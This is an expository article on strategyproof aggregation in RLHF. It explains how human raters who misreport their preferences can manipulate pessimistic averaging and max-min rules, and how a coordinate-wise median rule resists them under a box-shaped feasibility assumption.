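# Pessimistic median rules for learning from human raters who may misreport

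## Training one policy on the preferences of several raters

A pessimistic median rule is a procedure for training a single AI system on the preferences of several people, called raters, some of whom may misstate what they prefer. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare a system's outputs and an algorithm turns their comparisons into a goal for the system. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such rule, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. The rule makes sense within the paper's model of raters and of what they can gain by lying.

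### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic RLHF pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then show people two completions of the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, which gives any completion a single score, higher for the kind people chose. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its completions get high scores. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every possible completion for each prompt. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts and the last step used about 31,000. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and it is used mostly for matters of style and taste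 that nobody can write down as a rule.

The comparisons usually come from professional workforces. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one completion, on a scale of up to eight points, but training typically uses only which of the two they preferred.

Standard practice pools all raters' comparisons and fits one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when raters disagree, this fitting amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, defines an option's Borda score as the number of alternatives that voters rank below it, added up over all voters. A voter can therefore hurt a strong rival to their favourite by ranking it last, whatever they really think of it. *Open Problems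 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that annotators in AI training who understand the aggregation rule may similarly have reason to steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider raters who answer strategically to amplify a bias or reinforce a narrative they favour.

This argument rests on incentives, and they cite no rater who was found to have misreported. How much it matters in a given project depends on what the raters think their task is. Lambert leaves open whether professional raters follow the buyer's written instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, they have few preferences of their own to misreport. Misreporting is a greater concern when developers recruit people for their differing views and want the policy to reflect all of those views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, ideological motives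 and strategy as reasons to distrust a label, and the three can look alike in a finished dataset.

### Rewards, features and choices

The theory needs a precise account of what a rater wants. It assumes that d numbers, called features, describe any output a in response to a prompt s. Write φ(s, a) for this list of numbers. Each rater i has a reward parameter θᵢ, a vector of d weights, one per feature, and the rater's reward for an output is the weighted sum

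rᵢ(s, a) = ⟨θᵢ, φ(s, a)⟩.

In an example with two features, detail and caution, a rater has weights (2, 1). Output A has features (0.8, 0.3) and output B has features (0.2, 0.9). The rater's reward is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.9 for A and 1.3 for B.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls linearity a standard assumption in theoretical work on RLHF. It also points out that the reward has to be linear only in the chosen features, which makes the assumption less restrictive than it sounds. For example, a rater who likes detail up to a point and then tires of it fits the model if squared detail is added as a feature. Reward models used in practice also have a linear last layer, which commonly multiplies a language model's final internal representation of a text by a vector of weights to get the score. But training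 usually adjusts the layers underneath as well, whereas the theory takes φ as known, fixed and common to all raters.

A policy produces many outputs, so what matters to a rater is the average. The policy features z are the average of φ(s, a) over the prompts the system meets and the outputs the policy gives to them. Because the reward is linear, a rater's utility from a policy π depends on z alone:

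Jᵢ(π) = ⟨θᵢ, z⟩.

If there is one prompt, and the policy answers A three times in four and B otherwise, then z = (0.65, 0.45) and the rater's utility is 1.75. Two policies with the same z give every rater the same utility, even if they are built differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a quantity similar to z, which they call a model's impact, and measure utility relative to choosing between two options at random.

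In this example, an episode is a single prompt and its completion, as is usually the case in RLHF for language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues first treat this single-step case, which they call a contextual bandit, and then extend the results to tasks with several steps.

Raters do not hand over their weights. They answer comparisons, and they answer with some noise. The usual model of that noise is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a rater with rewards r₁ and r₂ for two outputs chooses the first with probability

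exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

For rewards of 1.9 and 1.3, the difference is 0.6 and the probability of choosing A is about 65 percent. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference, but multiplying all the weights by a constant does. A rater with weights (4, 2) ranks A and B in the same order, but the difference is now 1.2 and the rater picks A about 77 percent of the time. Under this model, a rater who answers more consistently therefore appears to care more.

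The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the weights is the reward parameter that makes the rater's recorded answers as probable as possible. It maximises the sum, over the rater's n comparisons, of the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of each recorded choice. Suppose there is a single feature, the first output has one unit more of it than the second in each of ten comparisons, and the rater picks the first output seven times. The estimate is the weight θ that gives the first output a 70 percent probability of being chosen, which is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

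Ten comparisons give only a rough estimate of that number. The standard error is roughly 0.69, so the estimated weight for a rater with a mild preference could easily have the wrong sign. With a thousand comparisons and the same proportion of choices, the error falls to about 0.07. If the rater had picked the first output all ten times, there would be no finite estimate, because a larger weight would always fit the answers slightly better. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that no true reward parameter is longer than some bound B.

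### What a dishonest rater controls

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes online RLHF, where developers can keep collecting comparisons during training, from offline RLHF, where they use a dataset collected beforehand. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs is an offline rule. Each of the k raters receives a fixed list of n pairs of outputs and marks the better output in each pair. The lists could differ in length, but using the same n for every rater keeps the formulas short. Because raters don't choose the prompts or outputs, they can falsify only their labels and can't affect how informative their own lists are.

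Kleine Buening and colleagues model a lie as a false reward parameter. An honest rater answers every pair with the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by their true θᵢ. A strategic rater picks another vector θᵢ′ and answers as a person with those weights would. For instance, a rater with weights (2, 1) might pretend to have weights (4, 0). Under the false weights, the reward difference between A and B is 2.4, so A wins about 92 percent of such comparisons instead of the 65 percent it would win with honest answers. This moves the fitted estimate towards (4, 0).

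Kleine Buening and colleagues fix the rater's strategy before any label exists, to keep manipulation separate from the correction of errors. Their definition compares two ways of answering, each with its own noise. If the rater instead answered honestly first and then flipped some labels, the two would be hard to distinguish, because honest answers contain accidental errors. In a hundred comparisons with features like those of A and B, the honest rater picks B about 35 times although A is worth more to them. Changing those 35 answers afterward could count as either manipulation or correction.

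The separation is imperfect. A rater who answers with their own weights multiplied by ten removes nearly all the noise from their answers, and this definition counts that as a misreport. The definition also excludes some lies, because it assumes that a lying rater answers consistently according to one false reward parameter. A rater who told the truth on most topics and lied on a few chosen pairs might produce answers that no single vector of weights would generate.

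A strategic rater also differs from the adversary in work on robust RLHF, which assumes that someone has corrupted some fraction of the comparisons, for whatever purpose, and tries to limit the damage. A strategic rater lies to increase the utility Jᵢ, which means getting a policy that scores well on their true weights. In an earlier framework by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, where raters report one after another, they try to influence the estimated reward instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues think people care about what the system ends up doing. This assumption affects the results, because a rater gains nothing from a lie that shifts the estimate but leaves the policy unchanged. A rule can therefore be safe even though its estimates are easy to move.

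### Welfare and strategyproofness

Any rule for turning the raters' data into a policy can be judged by how good the policy is for the group and by whether the rule gives any rater a reason to misreport.

For the first, the social welfare of a policy is the average of the raters' true utilities,

W(π) = (1/k) × (J₁(π) + … + Jₖ(π)),

and its suboptimality is the shortfall from the best available policy π₀:

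SubOpt(π) = W(π₀) − W(π).

A second rater, with weights (−1, 2), joins the rater with weights (2, 1). The second rater dislikes detail and values caution, and assigns a reward of −0.2 to A and 1.6 to B. Always answering with A has a social welfare of 0.85, and always answering with B has 1.45, the highest possible with these two outputs. The policy that produces A three times in four has a welfare of 1.0, so its suboptimality is 0.45. Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes instead report the ratio of the policy's welfare to the highest possible welfare, which is about 0.69 here.

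Using average utility as the measure of the common good is open to dispute. Wojtowicz and colleagues defend weighted sums with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under that theorem, if the group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. A plain average gives a rater with long θᵢ more influence than one with short θᵢ, which tempts raters to exaggerate. The objective also assumes that the raters represent the population the system will serve.

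For the second yardstick, let Dᵢ be the data rater i supplies when honest, Dᵢ′ the data from a false parameter θᵢ′, and D₋ᵢ the data from everybody else. A rule is strategyproof if

E(Jᵢ(π from Dᵢ and D₋ᵢ)) ≥ E(Jᵢ(π from Dᵢ′ and D₋ᵢ))

for every rater, every false parameter and every possible D₋ᵢ. The expectation E runs over the noise in rater i's own answers, and both sides use the rater's true utility. In words, no rater can expect to do better by lying, whatever the others have reported. That last condition is demanding. The others may be honest, or colluding, or answering at random, and honesty still has to be a best response. A weaker standard asks only that honesty pay when everyone else is honest too.

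A rule is ε-strategyproof, or approximately strategyproof, if the same inequality holds with a small number ε subtracted from the right-hand side. If a rater's expected utility is 1.30 from answering honestly and 1.35 from the best lie, then ε is at least 0.05. Whether a gain of 0.05 tempts a rater to lie depends on how hard it is to work out the lie.

Neither criterion is much use alone. A rule that ignores the data and always deploys the same policy is perfectly strategyproof. Exactly strategyproof rules that do use the raters' data lose a large share of the attainable welfare in the worst case, so Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for approximate strategyproofness.

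### Doing without payments

Economists' standard remedy for misreporting is to use payments. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the loss that their report imposes on the others, which makes honesty the best strategy while still maximising total welfare. Several research teams have applied this idea to AI training. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues proved that when training maximises welfare without payments, groups gain by misreporting under conditions that the researchers expect to hold most of the time. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), Park, Liu and colleagues designed a VCG-style charge for raters and showed that ordinary gradient descent can handle the optimisation, which is an advantage because the classical mechanism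 is often intractable to compute.

These mechanisms assume that participants can express their utilities in money, as *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes. That is plausible for advertisers bidding over the text a model produces, but much less so for a rater who cares how a chatbot talks about abortion. Developers also pay raters for their work, and would have to start charging them for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues say only that payments are often impractical, and look for an aggregation rule that itself removes most of the incentive to lie.

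The pessimistic median rule has three steps. First, it fits a reward parameter to each rater separately by maximum likelihood and builds a confidence set around each estimate, which is the range of parameters plausible given that rater's answers. Second, it combines the raters by taking the median weight for each feature instead of the average, so a rater whose weight is already above the median can't shift the median by exaggerating that weight. Third, it judges each policy by the worst of the medians consistent with the confidence sets and picks the policy whose worst case is best, which is why the rule is called pessimistic. The first step departs from ordinary practice because it needs a dataset that records who made each comparison and includes enough comparisons from each rater to fit that rater alone.

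## Pessimistic averaging and how one rater can exploit it

The pessimism in the pessimistic median rule comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm cannot test the policy it chooses. Before Kleine Buening and colleagues combined pessimism with a median, other researchers had combined it with an average of the raters' utilities. Pessimistic averaging handles scarce data well, but a single dishonest rater can manipulate it for their own benefit.

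### Choosing from noisy estimates

Suppose ten options are all worth zero, and an experimenter measures each once, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each measurement is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5, so the option with the highest estimate will usually be worth less than its estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. The choice and the errors depend on the same data, so picking a high estimate tends to mean picking one with a large upward error.

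The effect can cause large losses when a poor option has few records. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which the best option always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/4. If the dataset holds 499 trials of the best option and one of the other, there is a one-in-four chance that the single trial gave 1, which would make the worse option look twice as good. They also prove that a larger dataset does not guarantee a smaller loss. For every dataset size from 500 upward, there is a problem in which picking the option with the highest average loses almost 0.3 in expectation, even though the best option makes up more than 90 percent of the dataset.

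Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each average before comparing. For an option with N trials, out of m options, the penalty is

√(ln(2m/δ) / (2N)),

where δ is the probability of error that the user accepts. The result is a lower confidence bound, a figure that the option's true worth very probably exceeds. With two options and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.07 for the option with 499 trials and 1.48 for the option with one. The scores become 0.43 and −0.48, and the better option wins.

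A short argument shows why this works in general. Write μ(a) for the true worth of option a, μ̂(a) for its estimate and Γ(a) for its penalty, and suppose that every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. Let â be the option with the highest penalised estimate and a₀ the option that is really best. Then

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a₀) − Γ(a₀) ≥ μ(a₀) − 2Γ(a₀).

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within its penalty of the true value, and the middle step holds because â has the highest penalized estimate. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best option. This bound does not depend on the other options' penalties, so poor data on those options do no harm. Jin and colleagues prove the same for tasks with several steps, where the penalties add up along the path that the best policy takes. Much of the earlier theory had assumed that the dataset covered every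 option well, which real datasets often do not.

Copying the most frequent option in a dataset sometimes works better than pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best option makes up more than half of the records, as it might if experts produced them, the error from copying shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset. The error of the lower confidence bound shrinks only as the inverse square root of that size, up to a logarithmic factor. Unlike pessimism, though, copying fails completely once the best option makes up less than half of the records.

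### The confidence set around one rater's estimate

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) brought pessimism to RLHF for data that come from a single reward parameter θ. The unknown θ is a vector, and a rater's comparisons usually determine some of its directions more precisely than others.

For comparison j, let xⱼ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs. The matrix

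Σ = (1/n) × (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)

measures how strongly the comparisons test each direction. The confidence set around the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ contains every θ with

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ f, where f = C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

C is a constant that the theory leaves unspecified, and γ is a measure of curvature. The set is an ellipsoid, long in the directions that the comparisons rarely test. With probability at least 1 − δ it contains the true parameter. (If Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small number λ to its diagonal and a term λB² under the square root.)

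The radius f, which is of order √(d/n), comes from the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood would peak at the true parameter, so its slope there would be zero. With n comparisons, noise in the answers leaves a slope there of about √(d/n). The curvature is at least γ, so the distance from the true parameter to the estimate, where the function actually peaks, is at most roughly the slope divided by γ.

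The curvature is low when answers are predictable. If a rater's rewards for two outputs differ by u, the comparison contributes a curvature of 1/(2 + eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ). This is a quarter at u = 0 and falls towards zero as u grows, because a nearly certain answer gives little information about the size of the difference. γ is the lowest value of this expression. If feature vectors have length at most L and reward parameters have length at most B, u can be as large as 2LB, so the proof by Zhu and colleagues uses γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

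Their lemma, however, has LB in place of 2LB, and Kleine Buening and colleagues restate it in that form. LB would be right if L bounded the feature differences instead of the features. The discrepancy changes the constant but not how the error falls with n. The radius is 1.9 times as large with the proof's value as with the lemma's when LB = 1, and about 146 times as large when LB = 5.

For a policy with features z, the lowest utility over the ellipsoid has a simple formula, if one ignores the cap B:

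⟨θ̂, z⟩ − f × c(z), where c(z) = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

The number c(z) is the policy's coverage coefficient. In the earlier example, outputs A and B have features (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9) for detail and caution. Suppose that nine comparisons in ten test one unit of detail and the tenth tests one unit of caution, that the estimated weights are (1, 1.2), and that f = 0.2. B has the higher estimated utility, 1.28 against 1.16. But most of B's estimated utility comes from caution, which few comparisons tested, so its coverage coefficient is 2.85, while A's is 1.27. After the penalty, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.71, so the pessimistic rule picks A.

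The three-step argument from the previous section carries over. If the best policy has features z₀, the suboptimality of the pessimistic choice is at most 2f × c(z₀), so it is enough for the data to cover the best policy well. The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one, so the rule does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

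Two outputs with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) differ only in the second feature. Comparing them gives no information about the first, so c(z) is infinite for both. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the user subtract a fixed reference vector from all feature vectors. Subtracting (1, 0) reduces c(z) to at most 1 for both outputs and doesn't change how policies rank under any given θ. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't make this adjustment.

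Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which the plain maximum likelihood estimate fails no matter how many comparisons there are. It has four outputs and true weights (−1, 0.1) on two features. A third feature is absent from all four outputs. One comparison is between outputs 2 and 3, and all the others are between outputs 1 and 2. The last column assumes 1,000 comparisons.

| Output | Features | True reward | Coverage coefficient |
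|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 31.6 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 31.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Only the comparison between outputs 2 and 3 tests the first feature. The rater chooses output 2, the worse of the two, about 27 percent of the time. When that happens, the estimate of the first weight is positive and output 1 or 2 looks best, although both are worse than output 4 by at least one unit of reward. Adding comparisons does not help, because the added ones all test the second feature. By the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Under the pessimistic rule, the penalty on outputs 1 and 2 does not shrink as n grows, while the penalty on output 4 and the loss both fall with 1/√n.

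Nobody can compute this ellipsoid directly for a large neural network. Developers usually keep the trained policy close to the original one, which Zhu and colleagues regard as an approximation to the ellipsoid, since the original policy mostly produces outputs like those the raters saw.

### Averaging over several raters

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Zhong, Gao and colleagues extended pessimism to raters who disagree. They circulated a first version in March 2024 and have since revised and retitled it. They use "party" to mean one person or a group with a stable set of preferences, and they assume that the dataset records which party made each comparison.

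Their opening example shows what pooling throws away. Half of a population values options A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons every pair comes out even, so a single reward model has no reason to prefer B, which is the compromise. With a separate reward for each party, the developer can choose how to weigh them. Zhong and colleagues study three objectives:

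- utilitarian welfare, the average of the parties' utilities;
- Nash welfare, their geometric mean;
- egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off party.

The last two pick B. The average does not separate the options, since each is worth 1/2.

The procedure estimates a reward parameter for each party, draws a confidence ellipsoid around each estimate, and gives every policy the lowest welfare that any combination of parameters from the ellipsoids allows. It then picks the policy with the highest score. For the utilitarian objective, the worst case for the average is the average of the worst cases, so with k parties the score is

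(1/k) × [(⟨θ̂₁, z⟩ − f × c₁(z)) + … + (⟨θ̂ₖ, z⟩ − f × cₖ(z))].

Each party answered its own comparisons, so each has its own coverage coefficient. For all three objectives, the suboptimality is of order f times the largest of these coefficients for the best policy.

In the current version, Zhong and colleagues fit the parties' reward parameters jointly, assuming that they all lie in a shared space of r dimensions, with r much smaller than d. This replaces d in the radius with roughly r² + d·r²·ln(d)/k. With 100 features, 3 shared dimensions and 500 parties, that is about 17 instead of 100, which makes the radius about 2.4 times smaller if the constants are equal. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, joint fitting lost less Nash welfare than separate fitting at every sample size, while a single pooled model still had a substantial loss even with the most data. However, joint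 fitting also lets one party's false answers influence the estimates for everyone else.

Nash welfare also needs positive utilities, so the procedure adds a constant to all rewards. Comparisons can't determine this constant, but its value can change which policy wins. If one policy gives two parties utilities of 1 and 4 and another gives them 2.2 each, the geometric means are 2 and 2.2, so the equal policy wins. If we add 10 to every utility, the means become 12.4 and 12.2, and the unequal policy wins.

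### A lie that pays

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse the utilitarian version, which they call Pessimistic Social Welfare. They give each rater so many comparisons that the estimates are exact. Their first example has two raters, with true weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two possible outputs are a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0).

Output a is worth 1/2 to each rater, while output b is worth 3/4 to the first and 0 to the second. If both raters answer honestly, the rule picks a, because its average is 1/2 and b's is 3/8. Suppose the first rater instead answers as if their weights were (1, −1). Under these weights, a is worth 0 to them and b is still worth 3/4, so a's average drops to 1/4, b's stays at 3/8, and the rule picks b. The first rater's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0, and true average welfare falls from 1/2 to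 3/8.

The first rater reported their own feature correctly and feigned a dislike of the other feature, which they don't care about. This cancelled the second rater's weight in the average. Any report (1, −t) with t above 1/2 would have worked, so the lie could have been milder.

The same lie also changes the choice from a to b under Nash welfare. If the procedure adds 2 to every utility, the product of the two utilities is 6.25 for a and 5.5 for b when both raters are honest. When the first rater lies, the product for a falls to 5, while the product for b stays at 5.5.

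Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, picks the policy whose lowest utility across raters is highest. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the outputs and the first rater, and give the second rater weights (1/2, 1/2). Honest answers lead to a, which is worth 1/2 to both raters. If the first rater again reports (1, −1), a appears to give them zero utility, so the method picks b instead. The first rater's true utility rises to 3/4, and the second rater's falls to 3/8.

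### One rater against many

A further construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues has three features and k raters instead of two, and a single liar destroys nearly all the welfare. With k = 11, B = 1 and L = 1, ten raters have weights (0.1, 0, 0), so they mildly value the first feature. The eleventh has weights (0, 1, 0). Nobody values the third feature, which might be some formatting habit. Output a has features (0.99, 0, 0), and output b has features (0, 0.1, 0.995).

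If everyone reports honestly, a is worth 0.99 in total, all of it to the other ten raters, and b is worth 0.1, all of it to the eleventh, so the rule picks a. If the eleventh rater reports (0, 0, 1), b appears to be worth 0.995 in total, and the rule picks b. The eleventh rater's true utility rises from 0 to 0.1, while the total true utility falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Shrinking b's second feature can make that remaining total arbitrarily small.

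The rule already caps the length of any reported parameter at B, but the cap doesn't stop this false report, which has a length of exactly 1, the same as the liar's true parameter. The report works by moving all of the liar's permitted weight onto a feature that only b has and to which no honest rater gives an opposing weight.

The margin between 0.995 and 0.99 is small and shrinks with b's valued feature, so with limited data, estimation errors could hide it. But the margin is small only because of the features chosen for this example. If a had features (0.8, 0, 0), the lie would succeed by a margin of almost 0.2, and total utility would still fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

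According to the proposition, welfare is close to BL under the best policy and close to zero under the manipulated one. These figures are sums over the raters, but the paper defines welfare as the average. Dividing by k gives a loss of about BL/k, or 0.08 in the example with eleven raters. The relative loss is unchanged, as the manipulated policy still achieves only a tenth of the attainable welfare.

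With exact estimates, one liar can lower average welfare in absolute terms by at most 4BL/k, which is small when there are many raters. This is because a false report within the cap moves the sum of the raters' weights by at most 2B, and the features of two policies differ by at most 2L. The liar can cause a near-total relative loss only if the other raters' combined preference is weak, either because each of them cares little, as here, or because strong preferences on opposite sides nearly cancel. If the ten had weights of (1, 0, 0), output a would be worth 9.9 in total and the lie would fail.

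### What the confidence sets contain

Pessimism guards against sampling error but not against lying. Each rater's ellipsoid is centred on the estimate from that rater's recorded answers. If the rater answers according to false weights, the concentration bound applies to those weights, and the ellipsoid contains them with probability at least 1 − δ. Collecting more comparisons from that rater shrinks the ellipsoid around the false weights. Zhong and colleagues say that their pessimism addresses statistical uncertainty, and they assume that nobody answers strategically.

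The penalty does not change when a rater lies either, because it depends on f and the matrix Σ, and a rater's answers affect neither. In the example with two raters, if Σ is the identity matrix for both and f = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07 for each output. With honest answers, a scores 0.43 and b scores 0.30. When the first rater lies, a's score falls to 0.18 and b's stays at 0.30, so the lie puts b ahead, as it did with exact estimates.

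If few comparisons gave information about b and its penalty were above 0.2, a would win despite the false report. But the penalty would be just as large if both raters sincerely preferred b.

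## The coordinate-wise median when rewards are known exactly

Pessimism doesn't protect against lying, so the protection has to come from how a rule combines the raters' answers. To study that step alone, suppose again that the algorithm knows exactly the weights, true or false, that each rater uses to answer. The pessimistic median rule then picks the policy that scores highest under the coordinate-wise median, which is the vector of each feature's median weight across raters. Whether a rater gains by lying depends on how far the lie can move the median and how the chosen policy changes as a result.

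### The median of a single number

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied groups that choose one number, such as a tax rate. Each voter has an ideal value, called a peak, and likes an outcome less the further it moves from the peak in either direction. Suppose five voters want rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the group adopts the median, 30. If the voter who wants 40 reports any number above 30, the median stays at 30, and if they report a number below 30, it moves further from 40. The same reasoning applies, with the directions reversed, to voters below the median, and the voter at 30 already has what they want. If the group used the average instead, the voter who wants 40 could get it by reporting 90.

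With an even number of voters, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle values, which again gives voters an incentive to lie. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest example. Two voters want 0 and 1, so the midpoint is 0.5. If the first voter reports −1, the midpoint becomes 0, their ideal. Moulin fixes this by adding a fictitious voter with a fixed ballot. If that ballot is 0.3, the median of the three is 0.3, and the first voter can't lower it.

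Fixed ballots also generate many other rules. For example, with three real voters and two fixed ballots at the bottom of the scale, the median of all five is the lowest real peak. Moulin proved that every efficient, strategyproof rule that uses only the peaks and treats voters alike is a median of the real peaks and some fixed ballots. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this description, with its fixed ballots or "phantom voters", to another based on winning coalitions, groups of voters large enough to impose a decision.

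Moulin's theorem doesn't by itself show that a median of reward weights is strategyproof, because a rater's weight on a feature isn't a peak in Moulin's sense. Someone with a weight of 0.4 on caution wants a cautious policy rather than a group weight of 0.4, and would welcome a group weight of 5 if it made the policy more cautious.

### The lone liar against a median

The median prevents the most damaging lie from the previous section from changing the chosen output. In that example, ten of the eleven raters had weights (0.1, 0, 0), and the other reported (0, 0, 1). That report made the averaging rule choose output b, with features (0, 0.1, 0.995), over output a, with features (0.99, 0, 0).

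On each feature, ten of the eleven weights are identical, so their common value is the median whatever the eleventh rater reports. The median vector is (0.1, 0, 0), under which a scores 0.099 and b scores 0, so the rule still chooses a. The same lie fails against the median in any group of three or more, because the honest raters form a majority on every feature. With two raters, the midpoint median equals the average, so the lie works as before.

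This defence relies on the honest raters agreeing. When they disagree, a single report can move the median from one rater's weight to the next.

### Why some restriction is necessary

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any exactly strategyproof rule has a worst-case loss of at least (k − 1)/k in average welfare, in a problem where the best policy achieves about 1. With ten raters, that is nine tenths of the attainable welfare. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship, always picking one particular voter's favourite. It turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where a rater's favourite output is worth 1 to them, their second choice nearly 1, and everything else almost nothing. If everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and shares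 a favourite that is the dictator's second choice, the dictatorship achieves an average of 1/k instead of nearly 1. Randomising doesn't improve the bound, since a related theorem by Allan Gibbard limits strategyproof lotteries to mixtures of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

The construction gives each output its own feature. With three outputs, the feature vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the policy features z are the probabilities of producing each output. These probabilities add up to 1, so the possible values of z form a triangle, or a higher-dimensional simplex when there are more outputs. A policy can therefore raise one feature only by lowering another. No policy can have features (1, 1, 0), even if every rater would prefer them.

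To get around the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the possible values of z form a box. Each feature j ranges from lⱼ to hⱼ, and for every combination of values within these ranges, some policy has exactly those feature values. They call this the rectangle assumption because the box is a rectangle when there are two features.

### The proof, feature by feature

Let μ be the vector of medians. With exact rewards, the rule maximises

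μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂ + … + μ_d z_d.

In a box, each term can be maximised without affecting the others. The best policy has zⱼ = hⱼ if μⱼ is positive and zⱼ = lⱼ if μⱼ is negative. The policy therefore depends only on the signs of the medians, so a median of 0.01 leads to the same choice as 5.

A rater whose true weight on feature j is positive wants zⱼ to be as high as possible. For any fixed reports from the other raters, if the median is positive when this rater reports honestly, zⱼ already equals hⱼ, and no lie can raise it further.

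Suppose the number of raters is odd and the median is negative even though the rater truthfully reports a positive weight. Then more than half of the reported weights on this feature are negative, and they all come from other raters. They remain a majority whatever the rater reports, so zⱼ stays at lⱼ. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative true weight, and a rater with zero weight on a feature doesn't care about its value.

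The rater's utility is the sum of θᵢⱼzⱼ over the features. A lie can't raise any term, so it can't raise the sum. This holds whatever the other raters report, so the rule is strategyproof. The rule needs a tie-break only when a median is exactly zero, because every value of zⱼ is then equally good. A fixed choice for each feature, such as always taking lⱼ, breaks the tie without creating an incentive to lie.

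The argument also requires the median to be one of the reported weights, which the published proof assumes without justification. Suppose four raters give a feature the weights −0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The midpoint of the two middle values is −0.1, so the policy sets the feature to its minimum. If the rater with weight 0.1 reports 1 instead, the middle values become −0.3 and 0.4, their midpoint is 0.05, and the policy sets the feature to its maximum. Taking the lower of the two middle values or adding Moulin's fictitious voter removes the incentive to misreport.

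### A majority vote on each feature

With an odd number of raters and no zero weights, the median on a feature is positive exactly when more than half of the raters give that feature a positive weight. In a box, the rule is therefore equivalent to a separate majority vote on each feature, and only the signs of the raters' weights affect the result.

Exaggeration therefore has no effect, because a rater who multiplies all their weights by ten casts the same votes as before. Sincere strong preferences don't count for more either. If three raters give caution the weights 0.1, 0.1 and −2, the policy is as cautious as possible, even though less caution would raise average welfare.

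Choosing a different rule would not help much. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied voters who choose a subset of some objects. Every subset is possible, and each voter's preferences are separable, meaning that whether an object improves a subset doesn't depend on what else is in it. They proved that the rules that nobody can manipulate and that can produce every subset are exactly those that decide on each object separately by a list of winning coalitions. The objects here correspond to the features that the policy sets high, and linear rewards are separable. A designer could require a two-thirds majority for some features, or give certain raters a veto. But no deterministic rule that chooses a corner of the box can take into account how much a rater cares if it is strategyproof and leaves every corner open.

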